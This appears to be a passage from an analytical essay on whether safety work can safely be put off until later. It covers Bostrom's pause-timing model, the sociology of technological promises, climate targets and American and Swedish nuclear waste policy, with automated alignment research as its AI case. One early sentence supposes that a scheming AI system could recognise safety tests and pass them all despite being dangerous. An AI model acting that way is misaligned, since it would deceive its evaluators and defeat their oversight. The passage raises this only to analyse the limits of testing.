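Long waits make sense only if safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths during the wait, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done.

Bostrom then lets the speed of safety progress vary. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work without it, and progress is moderate. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up the research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". The fastest part might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and then a long slowdown as the tractable problems run out. Bostrom sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many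 versions of the model, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years between building the system and fully deploying it. In some, it is also worth building the system sooner to reach the windfall earlier.

This supports postponing safety work, but only if developers later stop and do it. If they hurry to build the system and then deploy it immediately, they get the greater risk without the windfall. The windfall also depends partly on the new system's research, and therefore on whether people can tell good research from bad. In a version with safety tests, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, but a scheming system that recognised the tests could pass all of them, however dangerous it was.

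The model justifies taking risks largely because it counts only people now alive. Human extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and including them would justify much longer delays for even a small reduction in risk. In a post introducing the paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the original plan included an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, which "might never get done". Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI development, and in *full speed ahead* he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

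Bostrom does not treat the model as a policy recommendation, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when a pause would help. If progress in chips and algorithms continues during the pause, AI may advance explosively afterwards. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at a few months, so a pause of a year or more would require rivals to agree or governments to impose it.

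## How promises about future technology shape present decisions

The case for waiting depends partly on how likely a later capability is to arrive in time. Announcing such a capability changes what people do before it arrives. Investors fund it, students train for it, and officials write rules that assume it. Some of them may drop other precautions because they expect to need them less.

The sociology of expectations studies these effects. It is a branch of science and technology studies, which examines how science and society shape each other. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) helped to define the approach. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarises their interest as how promising a technology creates conditions, such as investment, talent and legitimacy, that make the promise more likely to come true.

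A promise can affect present decisions even if it never comes true. A company that raises money to build a machine hires engineers whether or not the machine eventually works. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, observes that early hopes for fields such as stem cells often far exceed the results. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, recommend shifting from "looking into the future to looking at the future". They ask what people do because of a forecast, rather than whether it is accurate.

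### From promise to requirement

Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argues that people convert promises into requirements, and illustrates this with the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. The process is a cycle:

1. Researchers or companies promise that a technology will do something useful. The picture is usually vague at this stage.
2. Funders, officials or competitors accept the promise and begin to plan around it.
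3. The promise becomes a requirement. Its makers have said that the thing is possible, so others now expect them to deliver it, and everyone involved starts to specify what it must do.
4. The requirement creates a protected space for the work, with money, staff and time before anyone demands a finished product.
5. The work produces partial results, on which the researchers base new promises.

Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, note that the gap between the promise and the actual work may shrink as the cycle repeats, but not always. They add that the gap is usually much smaller when people buy a consumer product. They also describe cycles of hype and disappointment, in which an expectation grows, collapses and loses its power to coordinate people. It may later grow again with almost the same content.

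OpenAI's Superalignment project closely followed the early part of van Lente's cycle. After OpenAI adopted Leike's proposal, the promise became a requirement with a deadline, and the team's share of the company's computing power was to be the protected space. If the team never received that share, as Fortune's sources said, the cycle broke down at the fourth step, when the promise had already been public for months.

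People who promote a technology need not lose credibility when it fails. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observes that they blame too little money, too much legislation, or a society that was not ready. Each of these explanations is also a reason to try again with more support. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, add that promises help make a new technology appear necessary. People who see it as necessary are likely to treat a setback as a reason to work harder, and may stop considering alternatives.

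### Who is most confident

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missile guidance, and found that their confidence depended on how close they were to the technical work. People who build and test a technology tend to be cautious, because they have seen how measurements go wrong. People who use or promote the results without producing them are more confident. Outsiders are also doubtful, often because they object to the technology or have a rival one. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because uncertainty is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work.

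Brown and Michael applied this idea to xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissue into people. They studied two decades of documents, interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy specialists, and held focus groups with the public. Their interviewees remembered when hopes were higher and more people were confident. Since then, the problems had become better known and the trough had narrowed.

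The interviewees disagreed about whether newer technologies would disappoint as xenotransplantation had. A biotechnology researcher expected stem cells to run into the "same brick walls as xenotransplantation" in both efficacy and safety, and attributed the early optimism to the need to raise money. A potential user of the research thought stem cells were different because they were more natural. Brown and Michael suggest that people close to research are more likely to apply the lesson of one disappointment to the next technology. They base this on a small set of interviews, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding.

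Scientists can also be cautious in the laboratory and confident in front of investors. Brown and Michael explain this by treating the scientist as both a researcher and an entrepreneur who uses the research results to raise money. They see a problem of accountability, because entrepreneurs gain at once when a promise raises the value of their shares, while investors, patients and policymakers usually suffer the consequences if it fails years later. By then the entrepreneurs may have moved on to another new field.

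The people who build a technology are not always reliable judges of it. Lahsen, who interviewed and observed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than users at spotting the faults in their own models. It was also hard to say who was close to the work, because several groups at different sites contribute to a climate model and many people both produce and use the results. Builders' doubts about a technology are therefore more informative than their confidence in it.

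AI companies are even harder to place on MacKenzie's graph, because the same company trains the models, uses them for research and sells them. Readers are easier to place. Someone who knows only the best score of Anthropic's agents will probably be more confident than someone who also knows that one of the agents' methods made no clear difference to a production model. The people who decide whether to rely on automated alignment research may well know only that score.

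### Waiting games

A promise can also delay the work it is meant to encourage. Borup and Konrad describe how the very broad promise of *nanotechnology* brought existing research in physics, chemistry and biochemistry under one heading. This helped to attract money but gave companies no guidance on which products to develop.

*Expectations of nanotechnology enabled drug delivery systems* describes a "waiting game" over the tiny carriers that researchers hoped to use to deliver drugs. Large pharmaceutical companies and venture capitalists were reluctant to invest because they did not know how well a particular carrier would perform, whether there would be demand for it, or how regulators would assess it, so each party waited for another to act.

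A waiting game can stop a project that everyone thinks is worthwhile. Suppose a company would gain 10 from developing a carrier if regulators agree on a way to test it, and would lose 4 if they do not. If the chance of agreement is *p*, the expected gain from starting now is 10*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above about 0.29. But the company could wait a year to see what the regulators do. Waiting reduces the gain to 9 and avoids the loss, so it is worth 9*p*. Starting now is better only if *p* is above 0.8. Between 0.29 and 0.8, the company waits even though the project is worth doing. If the regulators are also waiting for a product to test, *p* will not rise, and the company will be in the same position next year.

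The promise that AI will do the alignment research is similarly broad. A government might wait to see what AI agents can do before deciding what evidence to require from developers, and developers have little reason to pay for evidence that no government has asked for. Opponents of nanotechnology could welcome an impasse that kept products off the market. In AI, the impasse could stall only the safety work while developers kept building more capable systems.

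### Thirty years of climate targets

The most detailed account of technological promises and delay concerns climate policy. *The co-evolution of technological promises, modelling, policies and climate change targets* (McLaren and Markusson, 2020) divides the history of climate policy into five phases. In each phase, policymakers expressed the goal differently and expected different technologies to help meet it.

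| International meeting | How policymakers expressed the goal | Technologies they expected to help | Outcome by 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rio, 1992 | Stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere | Energy efficiency, forests, nuclear power | Nuclear revival stalled; Britain completed one more plant |
| Kyoto, 1997 | Cut emissions by a percentage | Efficiency, switching fuels, carbon capture | Some fuel switching; hardly any carbon capture |
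| Copenhagen, 2009 | Limit the concentration of carbon dioxide | Carbon capture on fossil fuels, then on bioenergy | Negligible use |
| Durban and Doha, 2011–12 | Stay within a total carbon budget | Removing carbon dioxide from the air, mainly with bioenergy | Mostly still hypothetical |
| Paris, 2015 | Limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C | More kinds of carbon removal | Unproven |

Carbon capture and storage traps carbon dioxide at a power station and buries it. Its supporters promised that it would cut emissions from fossil-fuel plants by up to 90%. In the early 2000s the technology appeared in many of the models that governments used to plan climate policy, where it allowed a slower and cheaper move away from coal. In practice it got little further than research facilities. McLaren and Markusson say that the promise of "CCS-readiness", meaning that the equipment could be added to a plant later,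 even helped companies keep building fossil-fuel plants. American regulators' official confidence in a future repository did much the same for nuclear reactors.

Unlike ordinary carbon capture, bioenergy with carbon capture could in principle reverse past emissions. Plants take carbon dioxide out of the air as they grow, and the gas released by burning them for energy would be buried. Modellers adopted the idea although ordinary carbon capture had barely begun, because emissions had kept rising and models could rarely meet the target without assuming large removals later. Bioenergy was also easier to model than other kinds of removal.

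McLaren and Markusson think that promises about climate technologies persisted more because the technologies were easy to model than because of their likely effect on the climate. Automated alignment research may be prone to the same bias, since agents have done best on problems with a score that a program can calculate, and new results on these problems are easy to produce and publish.

Each technology in this history first appeared as a cheaper way to meet a target, then became necessary to meet it because governments had put off other measures while they waited. McLaren and Markusson see no natural end to this, because modellers can always add another technology. They expected that if politicians kept asking for scenarios that met the temperature limits, the next would be solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

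McLaren and Markusson say scientists may make such promises sincerely, and the delay may become visible only in hindsight. But they fear the pattern lets present elites pass risks to vulnerable people in the future and in poorer countries.

### Mitigation deterrence

The prospect of removing carbon dioxide later can deter people from cutting emissions now. Markusson, McLaren and David Tyfield called this effect "mitigation deterrence" in 2018.

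Some of the deterrence comes from the way climate models discount future costs. Many models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target, counting a dollar spent later as less than a dollar spent today. Suppose avoiding a ton of emissions now costs $100 and removing a ton in 50 years costs $300. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later removal counts as only $26, so the cheaper plan is to wait. At 2%, it counts as $111, so cutting emissions now is cheaper.

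This calculation assumes that removal will work. If it does not, the ton stays in the air. Suppose the damage from that ton is worth $200 in today's money, and removal works with probability *p*. At the 5% rate, the expected cost of postponing is 26*p* + 200(1 − *p*), so postponing is cheaper than cutting now only if *p* is above about 0.58. If *p* is 0.3, the expected cost is $148, and the apparent saving of $74 becomes a loss of $48. McLaren and Markusson therefore ask modellers to show in their scenarios the risk that the technology will fall short, and to produce some scenarios that do not rely on overshooting the target and returning to it later.

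It is harder to establish that promises caused governments to delay. Cutting emissions is expensive and unpopular, so governments might have put it off anyway and used carbon capture as a respectable reason. The changes in targets might also seem to reflect better science, as McLaren (2020) acknowledges in *A brief history of climate targets and technological promises*, and models did improve enough to link total emissions to temperatures. McLaren and Markusson reply that better science is only part of the explanation. Their national examples come mainly from Britain, and they concede that the targets, models and technologies did not closely track one another.

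A randomised experiment can test part of the claim. Researchers could tell half of a group about a future remedy, tell the other half nothing, and ask everyone how much of their own money they would spend on cutting emissions today. If the informed half would spend less, that would support mitigation deterrence. They might instead spend more, because hearing that scientists are considering something as drastic as reflecting sunlight could persuade them that the problem is worse than they thought.

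A study that finds no effect may have missed a small one. Suppose 50% of people support a carbon tax, and hearing about carbon removal lowers this to 45%. That drop could decide a referendum, but researchers would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. A study with 300 in each would probably miss it.

Testing members of the public also misses much of what McLaren and Markusson describe, because in their account the delay came through models, scenarios and government policy. A cost-minimising model will replace early emissions cuts with later carbon removals whatever voters think of either. For AI, the relevant people would be the executives who divide computing power between safety and capability, and there are too few of them for an experiment on this scale.

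### Promises that pay for their own fulfilment

Sociologists of expectations see promises as more than deception. *Expectations of nanotechnology enabled drug delivery systems* calls making them "almost inevitable", because researchers need attention and money before they have anything to sell. Pesch describes a cycle in which a promise attracts resources that help to fulfil it.

McLaren and Markusson mention one example from climate policy only in passing. In the first of their phases, Britain required electricity companies to buy power from sources other than fossil fuels, to support both nuclear power and renewables. The nuclear revival stalled, but wind power later became a major source of British electricity. An observer in the early 1990s would have had trouble telling which of the two promises to believe.

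Automated alignment research has also begun to produce results, at least on tasks that a program can score. Leike, who proposed it, co-wrote the weak-to-strong study. Without the promise of automated alignment research, fewer people might have worked on it.

The promise of a future remedy can attract money to develop it but also weaken present precautions, so its net effect depends on the size of each. If precautions prevent 40% of some harm, and a later remedy has a 20% chance of preventing all the rest, the expected harm is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48% of what it would be with neither. Promoting the remedy might bring in enough money to raise its chance of success to 30%, but also lead people to relax their precautions, which then prevent only 30% of the harm. The expected harm would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, slightly more than before. If the money had raised the chance of success to 40%, the expected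 harm would have dropped to 42%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of the money raised by a promise goes to the remedy. An AI company that attracts investment partly because it expects to solve alignment may spend most of that money on capability.

### Promises about AI

Several recent papers apply these ideas to AGI. *The Compulsory Imaginary* analyses essays about AGI and finds that they describe the future of a whole civilisation while making specific technical claims that help to make the description credible. The paper borrows the term "vanguard vision" for a future put forward by the people closest to a technology, who claim the authority to define which futures are possible and desirable. Readers who grant an AI company that authority may also accept its view of which safety problems can wait.

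*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is about "sociotechnical fictions", imagined futures that give investors, engineers and journalists a common picture to act on. These fictions do well when the future is uncertain. People can revive them after a disappointment, so they need not follow the usual hype cycle to its end.

Warnings can spread just as well as promises. Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about disruption and AI have done so well in the media. A plan to leave alignment problems to more capable AI combines a warning that the technology is gravely dangerous with a promise that it will help remove the danger. The warning gives people a reason to fund the company that offers the remedy.

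Forecasts can affect the events they describe, because what happens depends partly on how people interpret a technology and respond to it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of AI catastrophe for usually leaving this out. For example, AI companies expect that agents will soon run all of their research, which gives them a reason to buy the computing power that would make it true. A student who believes the same forecast may decide against a doctorate in alignment, leaving one fewer researcher to do the work if the forecast proves wrong.

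An analysis of essays and scenarios cannot establish how much safety work the companies would have done without these promises. Establishing that would require the companies' budgets and internal plans from before and after they adopted the promises.

### Questions for a deferral plan

This research suggests questions to ask about any plan that leaves a safety problem for later. The answers below are about automated alignment research.

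| Question | Automated alignment research |
| --- | --- |
| Who gains if people believe the promise now? | Developers, who can attract money and continue their work |
| Who pays if it fails? | Possibly everyone |
| What does it permit in the meantime? | Training and deploying more capable systems |
| What would people do if they did not expect the remedy? | More research by people, or a pause until they could check the work |
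| How much of the money goes to the remedy? | OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured in 2023; other versions of the plan give no figure |
| How confident are the people closest to the work? | Divided: Leike is hopeful, and Anthropic says its agents are not yet general-purpose alignment scientists |
| Is anyone waiting for someone else? | Possibly governments and developers, over what evidence to require |
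| Has the goal become easier since the promise? | Unclear, because different people wrote the different versions |
| What result would count as failure, and what happens then? | OpenAI set a date of July 2027 but did not undertake to stop |

The question about failure is the hardest to answer well because a shortage of resources, which Pesch treats as the standard excuse for a disappointing technology, is sometimes the real reason. If the Superalignment team never got the computing power it was promised, its early end is very little evidence about whether automated alignment can work. A plan therefore needs one test for whether the promised resources have arrived and another for whether the research has succeeded. The resource test can come much earlier, since anyone able to see how OpenAI was allocating its computing power could have checked within months whether the team was getting its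 share.

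## Licensing reactors before a repository existed

When the United States began to license nuclear power reactors, it applied neither kind of test to waste disposal. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the country's nuclear programme, had at least asked geologists for advice. The geologists met at Princeton in September 1955 and then studied the problem for two years. The National Academy of Sciences' *Report on Disposal of Radioactive Waste on Land* concluded that the country could safely dispose of its waste at many sites, though probably not in some large areas such as the Atlantic seaboard, and that cavities mined in salt seemed the most practical immediate solution. But researchers had not yet done most of the work needed to find out whether disposal was feasible, and the geologists called their conclusions "considered judgments subject to verification".

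According to *Model or Muddle?*, a critical history of Swedish waste policy, Sweden's early nuclear programme treated spent fuel as an asset rather than as waste, because reprocessing would yield plutonium for weapons or new fuel. Planners expected the waste left over from reprocessing to be small in quantity and useful in medicine.

By 1979, 41 American utilities were running some 70 large nuclear plants (The Wilson Quarterly, *Salvaging atomic age*, 1979). In June of that year Carroll Wilson, the first general manager of the Atomic Energy Commission, published "Nuclear Energy: What Went Wrong". The physicist Robert Bacher replied in *A time to find solutions* (1980), agreeing that reprocessing and nuclear waste had "required much more attention than was given" and that nuclear power needs the whole fuel cycle to work. Both men were writing after the accident at Three Mile Island, when it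 was easier to see what the industry had neglected, but the geologists had pointed out the missing research more than twenty years before.

### The American regulator's prediction

In the 1970s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the law required regulators to establish, before licensing a reactor, that its waste could be disposed of safely and permanently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which by then licensed American reactors, rejected this in 1977, holding that such a finding should be made when licensing a repository. But according to the agency's *Waste Confidence Decision Update* (2010), which recounts this history, it also promised at the time that, as a matter of policy, it would stop licensing reactors if it lost reasonable confidence that the waste "can and will in due course be disposed of safely".

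Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about larger fuel pools at two plants, Vermont Yankee and Prairie Island, whose licences would expire between 2007 and 2009. The court told the agency to consider whether it had reasonable assurance that the fuel could be moved elsewhere by then and, if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants.

The answer came in 1984, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Waste Confidence Rulemaking* (1984). The agency found reasonable assurance of five things:

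1. Safe disposal in a mined repository is technically feasible.
2. At least one repository will be available by 2007–2009, and there will be room for each reactor's fuel within 30 years of the end of its licence.
3. Operators will manage the waste safely until then.
4. Spent fuel can safely stay in storage for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expires.
5. More storage will be available if operators need it.

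The dates in the second finding are when the two plants' licences would expire, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was predicting a repository for exactly the period the court had asked about. It acknowledged that the decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and committed to reviewing it at least every five years until a repository opened.

The findings then became part of the agency's regulations, so people who opposed a particular reactor could not reopen the question in that reactor's licensing proceeding. According to *Waste Confidence*, a page on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, the agency relied on the analysis when it reviewed new reactor licences, licence renewals and storage sites.

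The agency revised the prediction twice:

| Year | When a repository would be available | How long fuel could safely stay in storage after a reactor's licence ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | By 2007–2009 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years, counted from the end of any renewed licence |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |

In 1984 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected a repository within 25 years, and in 1990 it expected one within 35. In 1999 it reviewed its findings and concluded that experience had confirmed them. Its draft of the next revision replaced the fixed date with a promise of enough repository space within 50 to 60 years of the end of each reactor's life. For a reactor licensed in 2010 and run for 40 years, that meant between 2100 and 2110.

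The final version dropped even this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the politics of finding a site were beyond its control and made it "premature to predict a precise date". By then the US Department of Energy had asked to withdraw its application to build a repository at Yucca Mountain, and the Commission's revision assumed that nobody would build one there. The Commission still kept its reasonable assurance. It had revisited the findings because it expected a wave of applications for new reactors and wanted to handle them efficiently.

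The prediction that a repository would be available "when necessary" set no date, so the repository could not be late. The agency took the phrase to mean that a repository would be ready before it could no longer be sure that storage at the plants was safe. If a later study found that storage was safe for longer, the repository would be needed later, and the agency had already told its staff to plan a study of storage beyond 120 years. The earlier predictions did set dates, and they were wrong, since no American repository for commercial spent fuel opened by 2009 or by 2025.

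The other findings have proved more accurate. Finland's licence for Onkalo supports the first, on technical feasibility, and American utilities have stored their fuel for decades longer than they expected to. These findings concerned engineering, in which a nuclear regulator has expertise. The second finding depended on whether Congress, a series of presidents and a state would agree on a site. The agency had no special knowledge of those politics and no power to bring about an agreement.

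### The ruling of 2012 and the rule that followed

Four states, a Native American community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 version, and in June 2012 the appeals court annulled it. Chief Judge Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, wrote that the judges shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" about whether the country could overcome the political obstacles to a repository. The court based its ruling instead on a federal law that requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions.

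Under that law an agency has to consider both how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. It can ignore the consequences only if the event is so unlikely as to be "remote and speculative". Reasonable assurance that a repository will open is a much weaker claim. Someone who is 90% sure could fairly be called reasonably assured, but a 10% chance of failure is far too high to ignore. The agency had never studied what would happen if no repository opened, and the standard table it cited for the fuel cycle's environmental effects also assumed there would be one. Sentelle wrote that the agency apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

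The court also faulted the agency's reasons for thinking that fuel could stay at the plants for 60 years. The agency had relied on past leaks from fuel pools without properly examining future ones. It had also considered how likely pool fires were but not their consequences.

In 2014 the agency replaced the findings with a rule on "continued storage" and a full study of the environmental effects of such storage, including the case in which no repository ever opens. For that case, the agency assumed that operators would move all fuel out of the pools within 60 years after a reactor stops operating and replace the dry casks every 100 years, and that some institution would look after the casks forever. If storage had to last for the million years that the fuel may need isolation, each cask would need replacing about 10,000 times. The agency accepted that a loss of institutional control would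 be "catastrophic" but considered it a remote possibility.

In *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule. The challengers objected that the agency had still not quantified the chance of failing to find a site. The judges held that a qualitative discussion was enough, since nobody had suggested how to calculate that chance. They called the assumption about institutions reasonable and necessary, and said that anyone who disagreed with the policy should take it up with Congress.

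Under the ruling, the agency did not have to consider ending reactor licensing when it wrote the rule, because the rule does not itself license any reactor. The agency considers refusing a licence when it reviews an individual reactor, but opponents of a new reactor cannot contest the effects of storing its fuel in that review unless they win a waiver, because the rule has already settled them. If the agency refuses a waiver, opponents can ask a court to review the refusal.

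The 2014 rule is more honest than the findings it replaced, because it describes what happens if the promised repository is never built. But the new study did not require anyone to find a site or design a repository, so it did not bring disposal any closer.

### Sweden's condition

In Sweden the law made some reactors wait. The Centre Party, which opposed nuclear power, came to office in 1976 in a coalition with two parties that supported it. Six reactors were running and two more were nearly finished. In April 1977 parliament passed the Stipulation Act, under which the owner of a new reactor could not load fuel without special permission from the government. To get it, the owner had two options, which KBS's *Safe Handling and Storage of High Level Radioactive Waste* (1979) gives in English:

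- produce an adequate contract for reprocessing the spent fuel, and show "how and where" the resulting waste could go into "absolutely safe" final storage; or
- show how and where unreprocessed spent fuel could go into absolutely safe final storage.

The four nuclear utilities set up the KBS project, short for the Swedish words for "nuclear fuel safety", in December 1976, when they learned what the bill would require. It finished its first report, now called KBS-1, within a year. Under its plan, France would reprocess the fuel, melt the remaining waste into glass, and return the glass to Sweden in steel cylinders. After about 30 years in an underground store, each cylinder would get an outer casing of lead and titanium and go into a hole about 500 metres down in the bedrock, packed in sand and bentonite clay. KBS assumed that the casing would last 1,000 years, although it expected it to last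 longer. After that, flowing water would take about 3,000 years to dissolve a millimetre of the glass.

The response to the Act was quick and detailed, but it existed only on paper. The first application, for the reactor Ringhals 3, consisted of the KBS-1 report and contracts with the French reprocessing company (Johansson 1978, *Radioactive Waste From Nuclear Power Plants*). Nobody had to build a repository or even choose a site for one. KBS drilled at several places, but only to show that suitable rock existed. *"Solving" The High-level Waste Problem*, by Sweden's anti-nuclear campaign Folkkampanjen, argues that real proof would have required shafts 500 metres deep with tunnels at the bottom. That would have taken several years, while finished reactors stood idle.

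### Who decided that the rock was good enough

The government made the decision, with advice from the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate. In May 1978 the inspectorate concluded that KBS-1 satisfied the Act. The government disagreed in October and refused permission because KBS had not shown that a large enough body of suitable rock existed.

Sources differ on whether the government accepted the rest of the design. KBS reported that the government had accepted the methods and conclusions in every other respect. *SKIs och regeringens ställningstaganden till SKBs forsknings- och utvecklingsprogram* (Löfgren and Andersson, 1998), a report for the inspectorate, found that the government had approved the reprocessing contract but taken no position on the disposal method. The difference mattered politically because, if only the rock remained to be settled, the reactors were almost ready to start.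 Folkkampanjen quotes the Conservative leader as putting their readiness at 99%. Centre Party members felt cheated, and the coalition broke up.

KBS then drilled more holes at Sternö, in the south of the country, which critics called "political boreholes". The inspectorate had to judge the results, but it had no geologists, so it appointed a group of eight. According to Folkkampanjen, seven of the eight concluded that the rock was unsuitable. The inspectorate's board, mostly politicians, approved it anyway by a majority. The test holes had struck fissures, so the board approved a part of Sternö where nobody had drilled. Folkkampanjen is a party to the dispute, but *Model or Muddle?* also reports no test holes in the part said to be free of fissures.

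Löfgren and Andersson describe the outcome more neutrally, saying that the inspectorate found acceptable prospects for storing the waste from at least two reactors, the number waiting for fuel. They add that KBS and its reviewers both worked to a forced schedule in a heated political climate. A new minority government gave permission for the two reactors, Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1, in June 1979.

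Later research partly supported the board's argument that the rock mattered less if the other barriers worked. Löfgren and Andersson report that fissure-free rock turned out not to exist, since groundwater moves through cracks even at great depth, and that specialists now rely less on the rock to hold back radioactive material. They still need rock with little groundwater flow and favourable chemistry so that the canister and clay will work. The board may have been right that a repository could work without perfect rock. But the safety analysis in the owners' application assumed a particular kind of rock, and the government had refused permission until they found it. Approving a place where nobody had looked for that rock did not meet the government's condition.

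Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident. Time's *A key vote on energy policy heartens pronuke forces in Europe* reports that 58% voted to complete the nuclear programme and 39% to abandon it. Parliament then decided that all the reactors should close by 2010. According to *Model or Muddle?*, ten of the twelve were still operating in 2014.

### What the condition produced

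KBS published two more designs, and the waste they were meant for changed:

| Report | Form of the waste | Main container | Reactors fuelled on the strength of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KBS-1 (1977) | Glass from reprocessing | Lead and titanium | Ringhals 3 and 4, Forsmark 1 and 2 |
| KBS-2 (1978) | Unreprocessed spent fuel | Copper | None |
| KBS-3 (1983) | Unreprocessed spent fuel | Copper | Forsmark 3, Oskarshamn 3 |

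Sweden soon gave up reprocessing, partly because of its cost and partly because the plutonium could be used in weapons. Four reactors had already received their fuel on the basis of the abandoned waste plan. Folkkampanjen reports that their licences were later based on KBS-3 instead.

Löfgren and Andersson point out, though, that several principles of the KBS-1 design survived the change of waste: multiple independent barriers, bentonite clay around the canister, and granite about 500 metres down. Critics could also examine a specific design for faults in a way they could not examine a prediction that a repository would exist by 2009. When the inspectorate reviewed KBS-2, it doubted that welders could seal the copper canister properly by attaching three thin lids one after another, and worried that pouring molten lead around the fuel rods might break them. It also warned that people in the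 future might dig up the repository for its copper or plutonium.

A government commission had already proposed in 1976 that Sweden seal its waste in canisters and put them in tunnels a few hundred metres underground. The Act added urgency, because the utilities could not use expensive new reactors until they had worked out the details.

Folkkampanjen complains that that urgency also encouraged them to play down problems. It says the authorities consulted 23 foreign bodies about KBS-1 but only six about KBS-2, and left out many of the most forceful critics. KBS-1 did not deal with the plutonium from reprocessing, because nobody had classed it as waste.

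In 1984 parliament replaced the Stipulation Act with a less strict law. Reactor owners no longer had to show how and where absolutely safe storage was possible, but they needed a research programme and a method that was acceptable with regard to safety and radiation protection. The last two reactors received their fuel under this law. Folkkampanjen considers it toothless, but it stayed in force after the pressure to start new reactors had ended. The owners had to submit their research programme for review every three years and pay into a waste fund whose spending the government controlled. Without such duties, they would have had little reason to continue the work once the last reactor had its fuel.

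The research took decades and met problems with the canister. From 2007, researchers at Stockholm's Royal Institute of Technology published evidence that water can corrode copper even without oxygen, whereas the safety case assumed that corrosion would be very slow. SKB, the reactor owners' waste company, applied to build a repository in 2011. Its announcement *Two statements on the Spent Fuel Repository* reports that the radiation safety regulator recommended a licence, while the environmental court wanted more documentation on the copper canisters. The government eventually approved the plan, and Space War's *Sweden approves plan to bury nuclear waste* notes that Finland is using the same technology at Onkalo. The condition therefore led to a usable design, but long after regulators had accepted earlier versions of the design as grounds for starting reactors.

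The American regulator predicted what other people would do, and when they did not do it, the regulator could change the date and go on licensing. Reactor owners did not have to produce anything to support the prediction. Requiring a demonstration in advance makes the owners do the work, and they have a strong reason to do it while their reactor stands idle. They have just as strong a reason to get weak evidence accepted, and so does a government that wants the electricity. Sweden's law left "absolutely safe" undefined and let a board of politicians overrule seven of eight geologists. A stricter law would have specified beforehand what the drilling had to find and given the decision to people who did not need the reactors to start.

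## Yucca Mountain: a dated obligation that was not met

Congress had already made a repository a legal obligation when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first predicted one in 1984. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the federal government responsible for disposing of spent fuel from commercial reactors. It set out how officials should choose sites, who would pay, and when the government would begin taking the fuel. The promise was unusually specific, but the government is now almost 29 years late in keeping it.

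### The promise of 1982

The Act directed the Department of Energy to compare sites on scientific grounds and select two for permanent repositories. According to the congressional memo reproduced by Hill Heat, the Act also provided for consulting the states, tribes and local communities involved and giving them benefits. A governor could veto a site, but Congress could overturn the veto.

Customers who used nuclear electricity were to pay for disposing of the waste. Utilities owed the new Nuclear Waste Fund a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour their reactors generated, and passed the charge on to those customers. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time generates about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its customers paid about $7.9 million a year.

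In return, the Act required the Secretary of Energy to start disposing of the fuel "not later than January 31, 1998". *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) explains that the Department repeated this date in the standard contract it published in 1983. The contract required the utilities to pay the fee and store their fuel safely until the Department took it.

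The contract gave the utilities grounds to sue if the Department missed its date. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could revise its prediction whenever the date began to look unrealistic, but the Department was bound by contract to companies that were paying for it to meet the date. The date was also ambitious, leaving about 15 years to compare sites, license a repository and build it. Finland has needed more than 40 years to get as far as an operating licence.

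### From two sites to none

In 1987 Congress amended the Act and told the Department to study only Yucca Mountain, at a time when most of the research that would show whether the site was suitable was on hold. Flint, Flint and colleagues recount in *Development of the Conceptual Model of Unsaturated Zone Hydrology at Yucca Mountain* that the Department had halted most studies of the site in early 1986 because of concerns about the quality of its data, and did not lift the order until late 1991.

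The January 1998 deadline passed without a repository. In 2002 the Secretary of Energy judged Yucca Mountain suitable, and Congress designated the site over Nevada's objection. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, ten years after it should have started taking fuel.

In 2010 the Obama administration moved to withdraw the application "with prejudice", which would have prevented the Department from refiling it. It also closed the office that ran the programme and appointed a commission to look for alternatives. The commission recommended looking for sites whose communities consented, and the Department agreed in January 2013.

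Washington and South Carolina, which hold much of the country's military nuclear waste, sued with private parties to restart the licensing review. In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to continue it. According to the memo, the agency's reviewers found in 2015 that the application met the applicable requirements, including that there be a reasonable expectation that the repository would protect public health for a million years.

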